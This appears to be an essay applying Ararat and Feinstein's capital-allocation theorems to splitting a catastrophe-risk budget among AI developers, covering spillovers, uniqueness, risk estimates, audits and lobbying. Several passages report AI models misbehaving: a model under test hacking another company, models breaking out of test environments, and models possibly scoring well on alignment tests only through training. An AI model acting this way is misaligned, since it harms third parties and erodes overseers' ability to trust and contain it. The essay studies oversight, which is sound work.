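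The cap also gives companies an incentive to split up. A developer with a 1.8% chance of causing a loss fails the test, but if it divides its models between two subsidiaries with a 0.9% chance each, both pass.

Using expected shortfall fixes the problem in the example. Within its worst 1% of cases, each developer loses 1,000 in 0.9 percentage points and gains 1 in the remaining 0.1, so each needs 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1 = 899.9. The pair needs only about 1,007, so if each developer passes alone, the two also pass together.

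Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, proved that this works for any two outcomes. In the worst 1% of cases for the pair, each developer's average loss can't exceed its average loss in its own worst 1%. Adding the two averages shows that the pair never needs more than the developers need separately.

The repair requires the two developers to hold about 79% more than the pair needs. According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), expected shortfall is the smallest coherent measure that never falls below value-at-risk, among measures that depend only on how likely each size of loss is. It is therefore the least demanding measure of this kind for a regulator that wants coherence and a test at least as strict as its original cap.

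If only safety effort counts as capital, the regulator can still express the rule as a limit on the probability of disaster. Suppose every disaster causes a loss of 1,000, and the regulator tolerates an expected shortfall of 100 for society, or 50 for each of two developers. A developer with a 0.05% chance of disaster has an expected shortfall of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so 0.05% is its limit. Together the two developers then have at most a 0.1% chance. If each disaster causes a loss of 2,000, the permitted chance halves.

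A regulator can make its risk measure coherent by replacing the plain cap on probability with expected shortfall or a similar measure. It would then also have to specify how bad each disaster would be, which the cap doesn't require.

### Bounded losses

Ararat and Feinstein assume that every actor's loss has a worst possible value. In their proof, they use this value to find an amount of capital that is certainly enough.

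Taken literally, the condition holds for AI, because no disaster can destroy more than everything that exists. But if very large losses are common enough, the requirement depends on exactly where the regulator sets the bound.

The table shows this for three kinds of loss. The formula in each row gives the chance that the loss exceeds x, for x from 1 up to the worst possible loss. The other columns give the 1% expected shortfall.

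| Chance that the loss exceeds x | Worst loss of 10,000 | Worst loss of 1 million | Worst loss of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/x | 561 | 1,021 | 1,482 |
| 1/√x | 10,000 | 190,000 | 1,990,000 |

The bound makes no difference if the chance is 1/x². If the chance is 1/√x, the capital requirement rises more than tenfold each time the worst loss rises a hundredfold, so it depends largely on the regulator's guess about the worst loss.

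Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to say which row of the table they resemble. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the field is changing rapidly, so agreement on the shape of the loss distribution doesn't seem close.

A Nash allocation can exist even if losses have no bound. Suppose a developer's part is its uncertain outcome Xᵢ plus its own capital plus a fixed fraction k of everyone else's. The risk of that part is

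ρ(Xᵢ) − mᵢ − k × (the others' capital),

so all that matters about the losses is whether ρ(Xᵢ) is finite. In the 1/x² case, expected shortfall is 20 without any bound, and the rule still works. In the other two cases it becomes infinite, so no amount of capital is enough and no allocation exists.

Irreversible harm raises a further problem, because its total depends on how heavily the regulator discounts the future. A permanent loss of 1 unit per year adds up to 50 units at a discount rate of 2% per year, and to 1,000 at 0.1%. Without discounting, the total has no limit. Choosing the rate is an ethical judgement that better measurement of AI systems can't settle.

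A regulator could avoid the problem of unbounded losses by counting any catastrophe as a loss of 1, however bad it is. But a developer would then get no credit for making a possible catastrophe smaller, since a disaster that killed a million people would count the same as one that killed a billion.

The regulator can therefore always set a formal bound on losses. But if losses are heavy-tailed, it should publish the bound and show how changing it affects the requirements, because otherwise the allocation looks far more objective than it is.

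### Self-feasibility and the division of responsibility

Whether every developer can pass without help, as self-feasibility requires, depends mainly on what the regulator makes each one answer for.

Suppose each developer answers for the damage its own models cause. A developer that hasn't yet released a model can keep it on secure computers or, in the extreme, delete it. A model that nobody runs causes no damage, so some level of precaution always lets the developer pass. That level may be ruinously expensive, but the condition requires only that it exists.

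A developer that has already published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, has no such option, because it can't recall the copies. This matters because such models are easier to manipulate and may be used without supervision, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The developer could still post money against the damage if the damage is bounded, but later safety work on its own computers won't change the copies. A regulator that relies on effort should therefore apply the test before release.

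Now suppose each developer instead answers for the harm that its own customers suffer. This might appeal to a regulator because victims would know whom to ask for compensation. The condition can still hold if developers set aside money, since a developer can in principle hold enough to compensate its customers for anything a rival does. It can easily fail if they rely on effort, such as testing, instead. If developer B's model helps someone start a pandemic, developer A's customers fall ill and A fails its test, no matter how thoroughly it tested its own model.

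The same difficulty appears when the weakest developer sets everyone's risk. An attacker who can choose among several models will pick the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose society is safe only if every developer has a safety level of at least 10, so that

Λ = (the smallest of m₁, …, m_N) − 10.

If the regulator gives each developer an equal share of this outcome, every share is acceptable only when the weakest developer reaches a level of 10. If B does nothing, A fails whatever its level, so self-feasibility doesn't hold.

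A Nash allocation still exists, because if every developer is at 10, every part is acceptable and none can cut. But no developer can comply on its own, and the regulator would have to punish all of them for the failure of one.

A different decomposition solves this. Let

Λᵢ = the smaller of mᵢ − 10 and 0,

so a developer loses a point for every unit below 10 and gets no credit for being above it. With levels of 5, 8 and 20, the parts are −5, −2 and 0. They add up to −7, while society's outcome is −5, so society does no worse than the sum of the parts. This is always true here, because the sum includes the weakest developer's shortfall and nothing positive.

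Every developer can now pass by reaching a level of 10, whatever the others do. No developer's effort affects another's part, so L is 0 and the only allocation has everyone at 10. The Nash rule here reduces to an ordinary minimum standard. The 2025 theorem covers this case, but the 2026 version doesn't, because it requires the parts to add up exactly to society's outcome.

One developer's precautions can also make another worse off. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) mentions security games in which attackers choose the least protected target, so each player has to do more when the others do more. Similarly, attackers who can no longer misuse developer A's model may turn to developer B's, which would then cause more harm even though B has changed nothing.

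Ararat and Feinstein assume that more capital for one actor never makes another actor's part worse, so neither version of their theorem covers this case. Suppose each of two developers needs a level of 10 plus s times the other's level. With s = 0.5, both end up at 20. With s = 1 or more, no pair of levels satisfies both conditions, because each increase by one developer forces at least as large an increase by the other. There is also no ceiling on the level one developer needs, because it keeps rising with the other's.

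Holding developers responsible for the harm they cause doesn't solve this problem, because the extra attacks do pass through B's model. A regulator could instead test every model as if all the attackers had chosen it. Each developer's requirement would no longer depend on other developers, but most developers would have to prepare for far more attacks than they would face.

### How far a rival's capital can replace a developer's own

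The 2025 existence theorem requires L to be below 1, which means that a developer's own capital always helps it more than a rival's capital does. No one seems to have measured L for AI developers. There is evidence that one company's actions affect the risk from others, but not of how strong those effects are.

Published safety methods are the most favourable case. If A publishes a way to monitor its models, B has to adapt it, and it may work less well on B's models. A unit of A's work might then be worth 0.3 or 0.5 units of B's own. L reaches 1 if the method works equally well everywhere and takes no effort to copy. It can exceed 1 if A has much better researchers, because an hour of A's research may then help B more than an hour of B's own.

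Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, spreads capability instead of safety. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that a flaw at OpenAI could have made it cheaper to distill a competing model. If B copies A's capabilities but not its safeguards, A's effort to prevent copying could reduce the danger from B's model more than the same effort by B to test it. L would then be above 1.

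Stolen weights have a similar effect, since a thief gets the whole model at once and can try to remove its safeguards. If the thief is another developer in the scheme, A's security also counts towards the thief's part. If the thief is outside the scheme, the regulator has to decide whether A is responsible for any harm that follows. Making A responsible would give it a reason to guard the weights. L would not rise, because the capital and the harm would both be A's.

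One company's AI agents can also damage another company directly. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. If the victim were held responsible for such damage, better containment at the company running the agents might help the victim more than its own defences would. If the company running the agents is held responsible, this channel adds nothing to L.

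The condition is stricter than these examples suggest, because the definition of L requires it to hold in every scenario and at every level of capital. Suppose B has already fixed everything it can in its own model, but its part still includes harm that A could reduce. One unit from A then does more for B than any further effort of its own, so no finite L exists. This is another reason to define the parts by who causes the harm.

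An L above 1 doesn't by itself prevent an allocation. Let

Λ_A = a − 10 and Λ_B = b + 1.5a − 60,

so that A's security is worth one and a half times B's own effort to B. A must spend 10, which gives B 15, so B must spend 45. There is exactly one Nash allocation, (10, 45), even though L is 1.5.

B would now like to pay for A's security, though. If the regulator counts such payments, B can pass its own test by spending 40 at A and nothing on its own effort, since 1.5 × 40 = 60. B saves 5, and A saves 10 because B's payment also covers what A needs. Total spending falls from 55 to 40. So where L exceeds 1, a regulator should probably let developers fund safety work at other companies and count it towards their own tests.

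The 2026 version of the theorem guarantees that an allocation exists for any L if the parts are concave and the theorem's other conditions hold. Naghizadeh and Liu had already proved existence for a simpler class of games, in which each player's effort is added to fixed proportions of the others' efforts. The main practical question about existence is therefore whether additional safety effort has steady or falling returns. It often does, because researchers tend to fix the easiest problems first, but some precautions have no effect until they are complete.

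### Three developers in a ring

The earlier example with no Nash allocation had parts that changed abruptly when a rival crossed a threshold. A Nash allocation may still not exist even if the parts change smoothly.

Suppose a testing laboratory costs one full unit, and each developer can use either its own or that of the next developer in a ring. A can use B's, B can use C's, and C can use A's. Two half-built laboratories can't replace a complete one. The parts are

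Λ_A = (the larger of a and b) − 1

Λ_B = (the larger of b and c) − 1

Λ_C = (the larger of c and a) − 1.

Each developer's best response is to spend nothing if the next developer spends a full unit, and to spend one unit otherwise. These responses lead to the same contradiction as in the earlier example, so no Nash allocation exists.

The example violates the 2025 theorem's condition on L. If B has spent 0.99 and A has spent nothing, another 0.01 from B makes A's part acceptable, but A would have to spend a full unit, 100 times as much, to achieve the same. If B has spent 0.999, A needs 1,000 times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as B's spending approaches 1, so no finite L covers all such cases.

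In the 2026 version, the example meets every assumption, including continuity, except concavity. A's part is zero when only A has a laboratory and when only B has one. If the part were concave, it would be at least zero halfway between these two cases, when A and B have each spent half a unit, but it is −0.5.

Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, give the same argument for three players who each decide whether to buy something that one neighbour can use. They took the example from Papadimitriou and Peng's *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021). Deligkas and colleagues identify rings with an odd number of players as one obstacle to an equilibrium. With four developers in a ring, A and C could build laboratories while B and D used them, or the other way round, so there are two equilibrium allocations. If a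 fifth developer joins the ring, there is no equilibrium allocation.

The three-player game does have an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Suppose buying costs 0.3 and going without costs 1. Each player then buys with probability 70% and has nothing to use 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Such an equilibrium doesn't help a regulator that wants every developer to pass.

An equilibrium without randomness also exists when sharing works in both directions. If each of the three developers could use any laboratory, one laboratory would be enough, and there would be three Nash allocations, each with a different developer paying for everything.

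The regulator could also have the developers fund one laboratory together. Each part becomes a + b + c − 1, which is concave, so a Nash allocation exists. But every division of the laboratory's cost is then one, so the regulator has to set the shares itself.

So existence fails when developers can share a precaution only after completing it and only in certain directions. For most other kinds of safety effort, existence is probably easier to ensure than uniqueness.

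### Uniqueness and the industry average

For uniqueness, L has to be below 1/(N − 1). Suppose a regulator judges each developer partly by its own capital and partly by the industry average, because some safety work benefits everyone. With a weight of s on the average,

Λᵢ = (1 − s)mᵢ + s × (m₁ + … + m_N)/N − c,

where c is the level each developer needs. One more unit from developer i adds 1 − s + s/N to its own part, while a unit from a rival adds only s/N. Dividing the second by the first gives

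L = s/(N(1 − s) + s).

Setting this below 1/(N − 1) and solving for s gives s < N/(2(N − 1)).

| Developers | L must be below | Weight on the average must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The second limit is much less demanding than the first, because each rival makes up only a small part of the average. Even in a very large industry, the theorem guarantees a unique allocation if at least half the weight is on the developer's own capital.

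The true limit is weaker still, because the allocation is unique for any s below 1. As in the earlier example with three developers and an L of 0.9, every developer has to spend something and all have to spend the same amount, so the only allocation is c for everyone. Naghizadeh and Liu's results imply that uniqueness also holds for s up to 1 if the developers need different levels.

The theorem's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but far from necessary here. With five developers, the condition holds for weights up to 0.625, but uniqueness fails only at a weight of 1, when each developer's own capital matters no more than any other developer's.

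Still, a unique allocation can be very sensitive to errors. Suppose four developers need a level of 10, and the regulator estimates that the fifth needs 11. Solving the five conditions gives these requirements.

| Weight on the average | Each of the four | The fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 18.2 |

If the fifth developer really needs only 10, then at a weight s of 0.9, the 10% error raises its requirement by 82% and lowers everyone else's by 18%. In general, the rule multiplies differences between developers by 1/(1 − s), so a regulator with rough estimates might prefer a weight well below the theorem's limit.

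### A weaker condition for uniqueness

The strongest link sets L, so one strong link can make the condition L < 1/(N − 1) fail even if all the others are weak. The proof supports another condition that doesn't have this problem.

Let Lᵢⱼ be the most that one unit of developer j's capital can do for developer i's part, in units of i's own capital. L is the largest of these numbers. If each rival j cuts its capital by dⱼ, developer i can make up for it by adding Lᵢⱼdⱼ for each rival. When no cut is larger than d, developer i's best response therefore rises by at most

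d × (the sum of Lᵢⱼ over all rivals j).

Ararat and Feinstein use the same constant L for every pair, which turns the sum into L(N − 1). Keeping the pairs separate gives a more general result. If the sum is below 1 for every developer, the best-response mapping brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so Banach's theorem again gives exactly one Nash allocation.

Suppose there are five developers, A relies heavily on B, with a constant of 0.8, and every other constant is 0.04. The constants sum to 0.8 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.92 for A and 0.16 for each of the others. The allocation is unique, although L is 0.8, which exceeds the original limit of 0.25.

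The test depends on how much help each developer receives, not how much it gives. Suppose a leading company's work is worth 0.9 units to each of four followers, and the followers' work does nothing for anyone else. Each follower's sum is then 0.9, so the leader's work causes no difficulty.

Economists already use this condition in simpler models. Naghizadeh and Liu derive a version of it for their games. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) calls such influences weak and shows that changing the units can extend the condition. Suppose a leader's unit is worth 1.5 units to a follower, and a follower's unit is worth 0.1 to the leader. The follower's sum is above 1, but if we count the follower's capital in units twice as large, the constants become 0.75 and 0.2, and both sums are below 1. Changing the units doesn't change the allocations, so the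 allocation is also unique in the original units.

According to Bayer and colleagues, suitable units exist exactly when the network's spectral radius is below 1. Roughly, this means that an effect dies out as it passes repeatedly from player to player. With two developers, the condition is that the product of the two constants is less than 1, as in 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The effect always dies out if help flows in only one direction. Suppose safety methods pass from the leading developers to those behind them and never back. The regulator can then work out the leader's requirement first, then the next developer's, and so on, so there is exactly one solution no matter how large L is. AI may fit this description if a few companies do most of the safety research, which makes uniqueness more plausible than it would seem from the original theorem.

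Ararat and Feinstein's three-bank example with infinitely many allocations lies exactly on the boundary. A unit from the third bank is worth 0.75 units to each of the first two, and a unit from either of them is worth two-thirds of a unit to the third. An effect that starts at the third bank therefore returns through each of the other two at 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 of its original size. These add up to the full original effect, so it neither grows nor dies out.

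Uniqueness could easily fail when developers help each other strongly in both directions. They might, for instance, be better at finding flaws in each other's models than in their own, because outsiders don't share the builders' blind spots. Naghizadeh and Liu give an example with this structure. Two players each need a level of 1, and a unit of the other's effort counts twice as much as a unit of their own. There are three equilibria, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). The equal one takes the least total effort, 2/3, but each player would prefer the one in which it does nothing.

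The pattern of links also matters. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) compares several conditions that depend on it, including one on the sums above and one on the network's lowest eigenvalue, which can be computed from the pattern. In Naghizadeh and Liu's games, this eigenvalue gives the exact limit if help is equally strong in both directions. For five developers with the same constant on every link, the limits are as follows:

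| Who helps whom | Limit from the theorem | Limit from the sums | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone helps everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Each helps its two neighbours in a ring | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Three developers and two others help only across the two camps | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Uniqueness is most robust when everyone helps everyone, because no group can relax without also losing its own members' help. It is least robust when there are two camps, which could happen if companies guard their methods from direct competitors but share them with companies in other markets.

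Suppose each developer needs a level of 60 and the constant across the camps is 0.6. If the two developers in the smaller camp spend 60 each, the other three receive 2 × 0.6 × 60 = 72 and don't need to spend anything. If the three spend 60 each, the two receive 108 and don't need to spend anything. There is also an allocation in which each of the three spends about 10 and each of the two spends about 41.

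This third allocation has the lowest total cost, about 114 compared with 120 and 180, but it is unstable. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) reviews a result that an equilibrium in this type of game is stable only if the constant is below a limit set by the links among those who spend. When everyone spends, that limit is 0.41, so the developers would tend to move away from this allocation after a small disturbance. When only one camp spends, the allocation is stable because the camp's members have no links with each other. A regulator that left the choice to the developers would therefore probably end up with one camp doing all the spending.

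## What a regulator would have to measure and enforce

The theorems of Ararat and Feinstein take four things as given: the probabilities of the actors' outcomes, a decomposition, the capital that each actor holds, and a fixed number of actors. A regulator of AI developers would have to estimate, choose or enforce each of them. (The examples in this section are invented unless they come from a named work.)

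### How likely a catastrophe is

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method: the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read each other's reasons and could change their answers. For each risk, the experts judged how likely each of five levels of harm was within five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

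The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Under business as usual, AI with dangerous capabilities tied with competition between developers for the highest average severity.

| Risk, under business as usual | Average chance of catastrophe in five years | 95% confidence interval |
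|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so individual experts disagreed by more than this.

A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% per year, or some 470 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the opening example. A regulator that believed the panel would conclude that the risk already exceeded the budget before any of it was divided. But the comparison depends heavily on which event the budget covers. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 4 in 10,000 per year, less than a hundredth of the panel's figure, which was for a much less severe event.

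The panel's figures also can't simply be added to get a total, because the risk categories can overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. With precautions, the panel puts five risks above 10% and the other 19 above 5%. If all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be above 77%. If they largely described the same events, it could be little more than 10%. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and none of the figures is for a single developer.

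Risk estimates for individual developers come mainly from the developers themselves, often in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports.

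Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

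In terms of the Nash rule, Anthropic passed because its models could do little damage, not because it held much capital. That reason stops applying as models improve, so a regulator couldn't carry the rating over to the next model.

METR's other reviews are similar. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

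A rating of "low" risk may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but a regulator dividing a budget has to know whether "low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the whole limit of 1 in 10,000. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet give such a number. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model was trained to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

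### When nobody knows whether failures coincide

Even perfect estimates for each developer would not show how often their failures coincide. In Ararat and Feinstein's method for handling this, the regulator keeps each developer's own distribution of outcomes and assumes that everyone's bad cases happen together, so that developer A's worst year is also developer B's. Under two conditions, requirements calculated this way meet the collective limit regardless of how often failures actually coincide.

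One condition restricts the risk measure to a narrower class of coherent measures, which includes expected shortfall. A measure in this class depends only on how likely each size of loss is. The average loss in one named scenario, such as a war over Taiwan, is outside the class, so a regulator that used it would not meet the condition.

The other condition is that the aggregation function is submodular in the outcomes:

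Λ(x ∨ y) + Λ(x ∧ y) ≤ Λ(x) + Λ(y).

Here x and y are two lists of outcomes, x ∨ y takes the better outcome for each actor, and x ∧ y takes the worse. Let x be the case where only A fails and y the case where only B fails. Then x ∨ y is the case where neither fails, and x ∧ y the case where both do. If D stands for damage, the condition becomes

D(both fail) ≥ D(only A fails) + D(only B fails).

Two failures in the same year must do at least as much damage as two failures in different years. Moving failures into the same year then cannot make the worst cases milder, so it cannot lower expected shortfall. A list of requirements that passes when failures are assumed to coincide therefore also passes in reality.

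In the two-bank test with expected shortfall and capital in place beforehand, the assumption raised the total by 2.5%, from 1.7593 to 1.8034. The increase was small partly because the banks' assets already tended to rise and fall together. It can be much larger for independent actors. In the earlier example of two developers with independent 4% chances of losing 100, the total would rise by 55%, from about 103 to 160.

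For rarer disasters, the penalty for failing together can fall to zero. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, and the losses add. The average total loss is 5. At most 5% of cases involve any loss, so the worst 5% include all of them, and the expected shortfall is 5/0.05 = 100 whether the developers fail together or separately. The penalty returns if the regulator counts simultaneous disasters as worse than the sum of their separate losses. With two such developers, if a double failure counts as 400 instead of 200, the expected shortfall is about 40 when they fail independently and 80 when they fail together.

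Many AI harms probably meet the condition on damage. Losses from separate cyberattacks roughly add up, and two attacks at once may overwhelm the people who repair the damage. But the condition fails for any harm that can happen only once. If one developer's model causes human extinction, a second failure adds nothing, so the total damage is less than the sum of what each failure would cause alone. The condition also fails when attackers need only one of several models.

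In those cases, the most optimistic assumption a regulator could make is that all developers fail together. In the earlier example of five developers with a 1% chance of failure each, the chance that at least one failed was 1% if they always failed together but 5% if they never did, so a regulator that used Ararat and Feinstein's method could underestimate the risk fivefold. It should use shares of probability that add up to the limit, as COSPAR did for Mars. A sensible scheme might therefore add up probabilities for irreversible harm and measure coinciding losses for harm that society can survive.

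### Who answers for which harm

A regulator cannot determine by measurement how to split society's outcome into parts. The experts in the Delphi study thought developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators were most responsible for addressing the risks, although users and the public were most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who is able to reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen.

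These criteria can point to different companies. Suppose a startup removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and a criminal runs the modified model on a cloud service to attack a hospital. The original developer could have kept the model private, the startup could have left the safeguards in place, and the cloud company could have refused to run the model. Each can plausibly argue that the damage should count against another company's share of the risk budget.

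Some harm might not be included in any developer's part. The panel rated competition between developers as severe as dangerous capabilities, but a developer responsible only for what its own models do isn't responsible for making its rivals hurry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report also leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. A company can limit the scope of a voluntary report like this, but if a regulator left such harms out of its decomposition, the parts could add up to more than society's true outcome, and every developer could pass even if society as a whole did not.

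Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report also estimates both absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. Under a shared budget, a developer would usually want only its marginal risk to count against its share. That marginal risk can be zero for every developer when attackers need only one of several models.

The choice would attract lobbying because it is worth money. In the example with damages of 60 and 40 and a tolerance of 20, every unit of tolerance that A wins saves A one unit of capital and costs B one. The total stays at 80, so the regulator can't settle the dispute by looking for the cheapest answer. Suppose each developer's share of the tolerance is proportional to what it spends on lobbying. If A spends x and B spends y, A gains

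20x/(x + y) − x,

and B's gain has the same form. In equilibrium each spends 5 and gets 10 units of tolerance, exactly what an equal split would have given them for free. With five developers and the same tolerance, each would spend 3.2, or 16 in total.

Developers already help to write the rules they would have to follow, and a company can sincerely want regulation while preferring a version that suits it. The main example in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill because it would override so much state law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed to its support for California's SB 53 and other costly decisions it had made for safety.

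The domination condition gives the public some protection here. If the parts may never add up to more than society's outcome, any harm that one developer sheds has to go to another developer or use up some of the tolerance, so its rivals would have a strong reason to object. To keep that protection, the regulator would have to publish the full list of harms and who is responsible for each.

### Developers that understate their risk

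Take the example with safety spillovers, in which developers A and B each need a level of 60 and each unit of one's spending counts as half a unit for the other. If A's reported need is n and B's is k, the Nash allocation is

a = (4/3)(n − k/2) and b = (4/3)(k − n/2).

With honest reports, both spend 40. Suppose A claims to need only 54.

| Reports | A spends | B spends | A's true level | B's true level |
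|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| A understates by 6 | 32 | 44 | 54 | 60 |
| Both understate by 6 | 36 | 36 | 54 | 54 |

A saves 8 by hiding 6, because B's higher spending replaces some of A's. Total spending falls to 76, below the 80 that the collective limit requires, although both developers appear to comply. A saves the same 8 whether or not B is honest, so B's honesty gives A no reason to be honest.

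The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the saving to remove the incentive to lie. If one unit of spending is $10 million per year, A saves $80 million a year. With a 10% chance per year that an audit discovers the lie, the fine has to be at least $800 million. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation of the RAISE Act wouldn't deter A even if an audit were certain to discover the lie.

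Detecting false reports is the harder part, because catastrophes are too rare to show which developers lied. A developer that reports half its true risk of 1 in 10,000 per year has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.95% if its report were true. No penalty based on catastrophes could work, so auditors would have to rely on more frequent events.

Suppose a developer reports that its models break out of their test environments about once a year, but the true average is five. If these events are independent, an auditor that investigates whenever it counts four or more in a year would catch this developer about 73% of the time, and would wrongly investigate one whose report was accurate about 2% of the time. This works only if the company logs the events and can't delete them, and if breakouts are evidence of the risk of a catastrophe. It is also much easier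 to prove in court that a company failed to report a breakout than that its probability estimate was too optimistic. According to Cotra, companies' present claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

Auditors also have to check what the capital is worth. They can easily confirm a bank balance, but an hour of testing may be worth a lot or almost nothing. If both developers in the example spend 40 but A's work is worth only 30, A's level is 50 and B's is 55. B now fails too, although it did everything the regulator asked. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring concern this kind of capital.

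Anthropic has partly allowed such audits. In October 2026 it began giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But it can still remove confidential information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers.

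That reason deserves some weight under a shared budget, since helping a rival advance may increase the total risk. A regulator could see the evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do. Cotra argues for publishing as much as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly to the company, and other companies can't learn which precautions work. The regulator could perhaps publish details of safeguards and keep secret the methods that make models more capable, though it won't always be possible to separate the two.

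Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any power METR has. The last objection is the most serious for a shared budget, because a developer that stands to save $80 million shouldn't be able to dismiss its auditor, just as a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

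### Entry, mergers and developers outside the scheme

The rule for dividing the budget can affect how many developers there are. Equal shares for each company reward splitting and punish merging, whether or not either changes the danger. Suppose a regulator gives five companies a fifth of the budget each. If one splits in two and the regulator divides the budget again by six, the two new companies together hold a third. If two of the original five merge instead and the regulator divides it again by four, their combined share falls from 40% to 25%.

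A merger can make safety cheaper. In the earlier example where A's security helped B more than B's own effort did, the two spent 55 as rivals, but a single owner would spend only 40. But a merger also leaves fewer independent teams to notice a shared mistake, and it reduces market competition.

A developer that doesn't take part is a bigger problem. Suppose five developers split a budget of 0.01% per year (1 in 10,000) equally, so each gets 0.002%. The table shows what happens when a sixth developer operates outside the scheme, assuming all the risks are small enough to add.

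| Risk from the uncovered developer | Total risk | What each of the five may create if the total is to stay at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 0.004% | 0.014% | 0.0012% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Nothing |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | The limit can't be met |

In the second row, the five would have to cut their risk by 40% because of an unregulated company. In the last row, society would be at ten times the limit even if all five shut down. Ararat and Feinstein's proof that a Nash allocation meets the collective limit does not apply here, because society's outcome includes a harm that is in no one's part. A regulator could set aside some tolerance for outsiders, as COSPAR did for countries other than the two superpowers, but only if it could estimate how much they would use.

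The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws exempts smaller developers from some duties. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but a small company with a very capable model could use a large part of the risk budget. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the budget better.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to bring under a shared risk budget. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a longer gap in cybersecurity.

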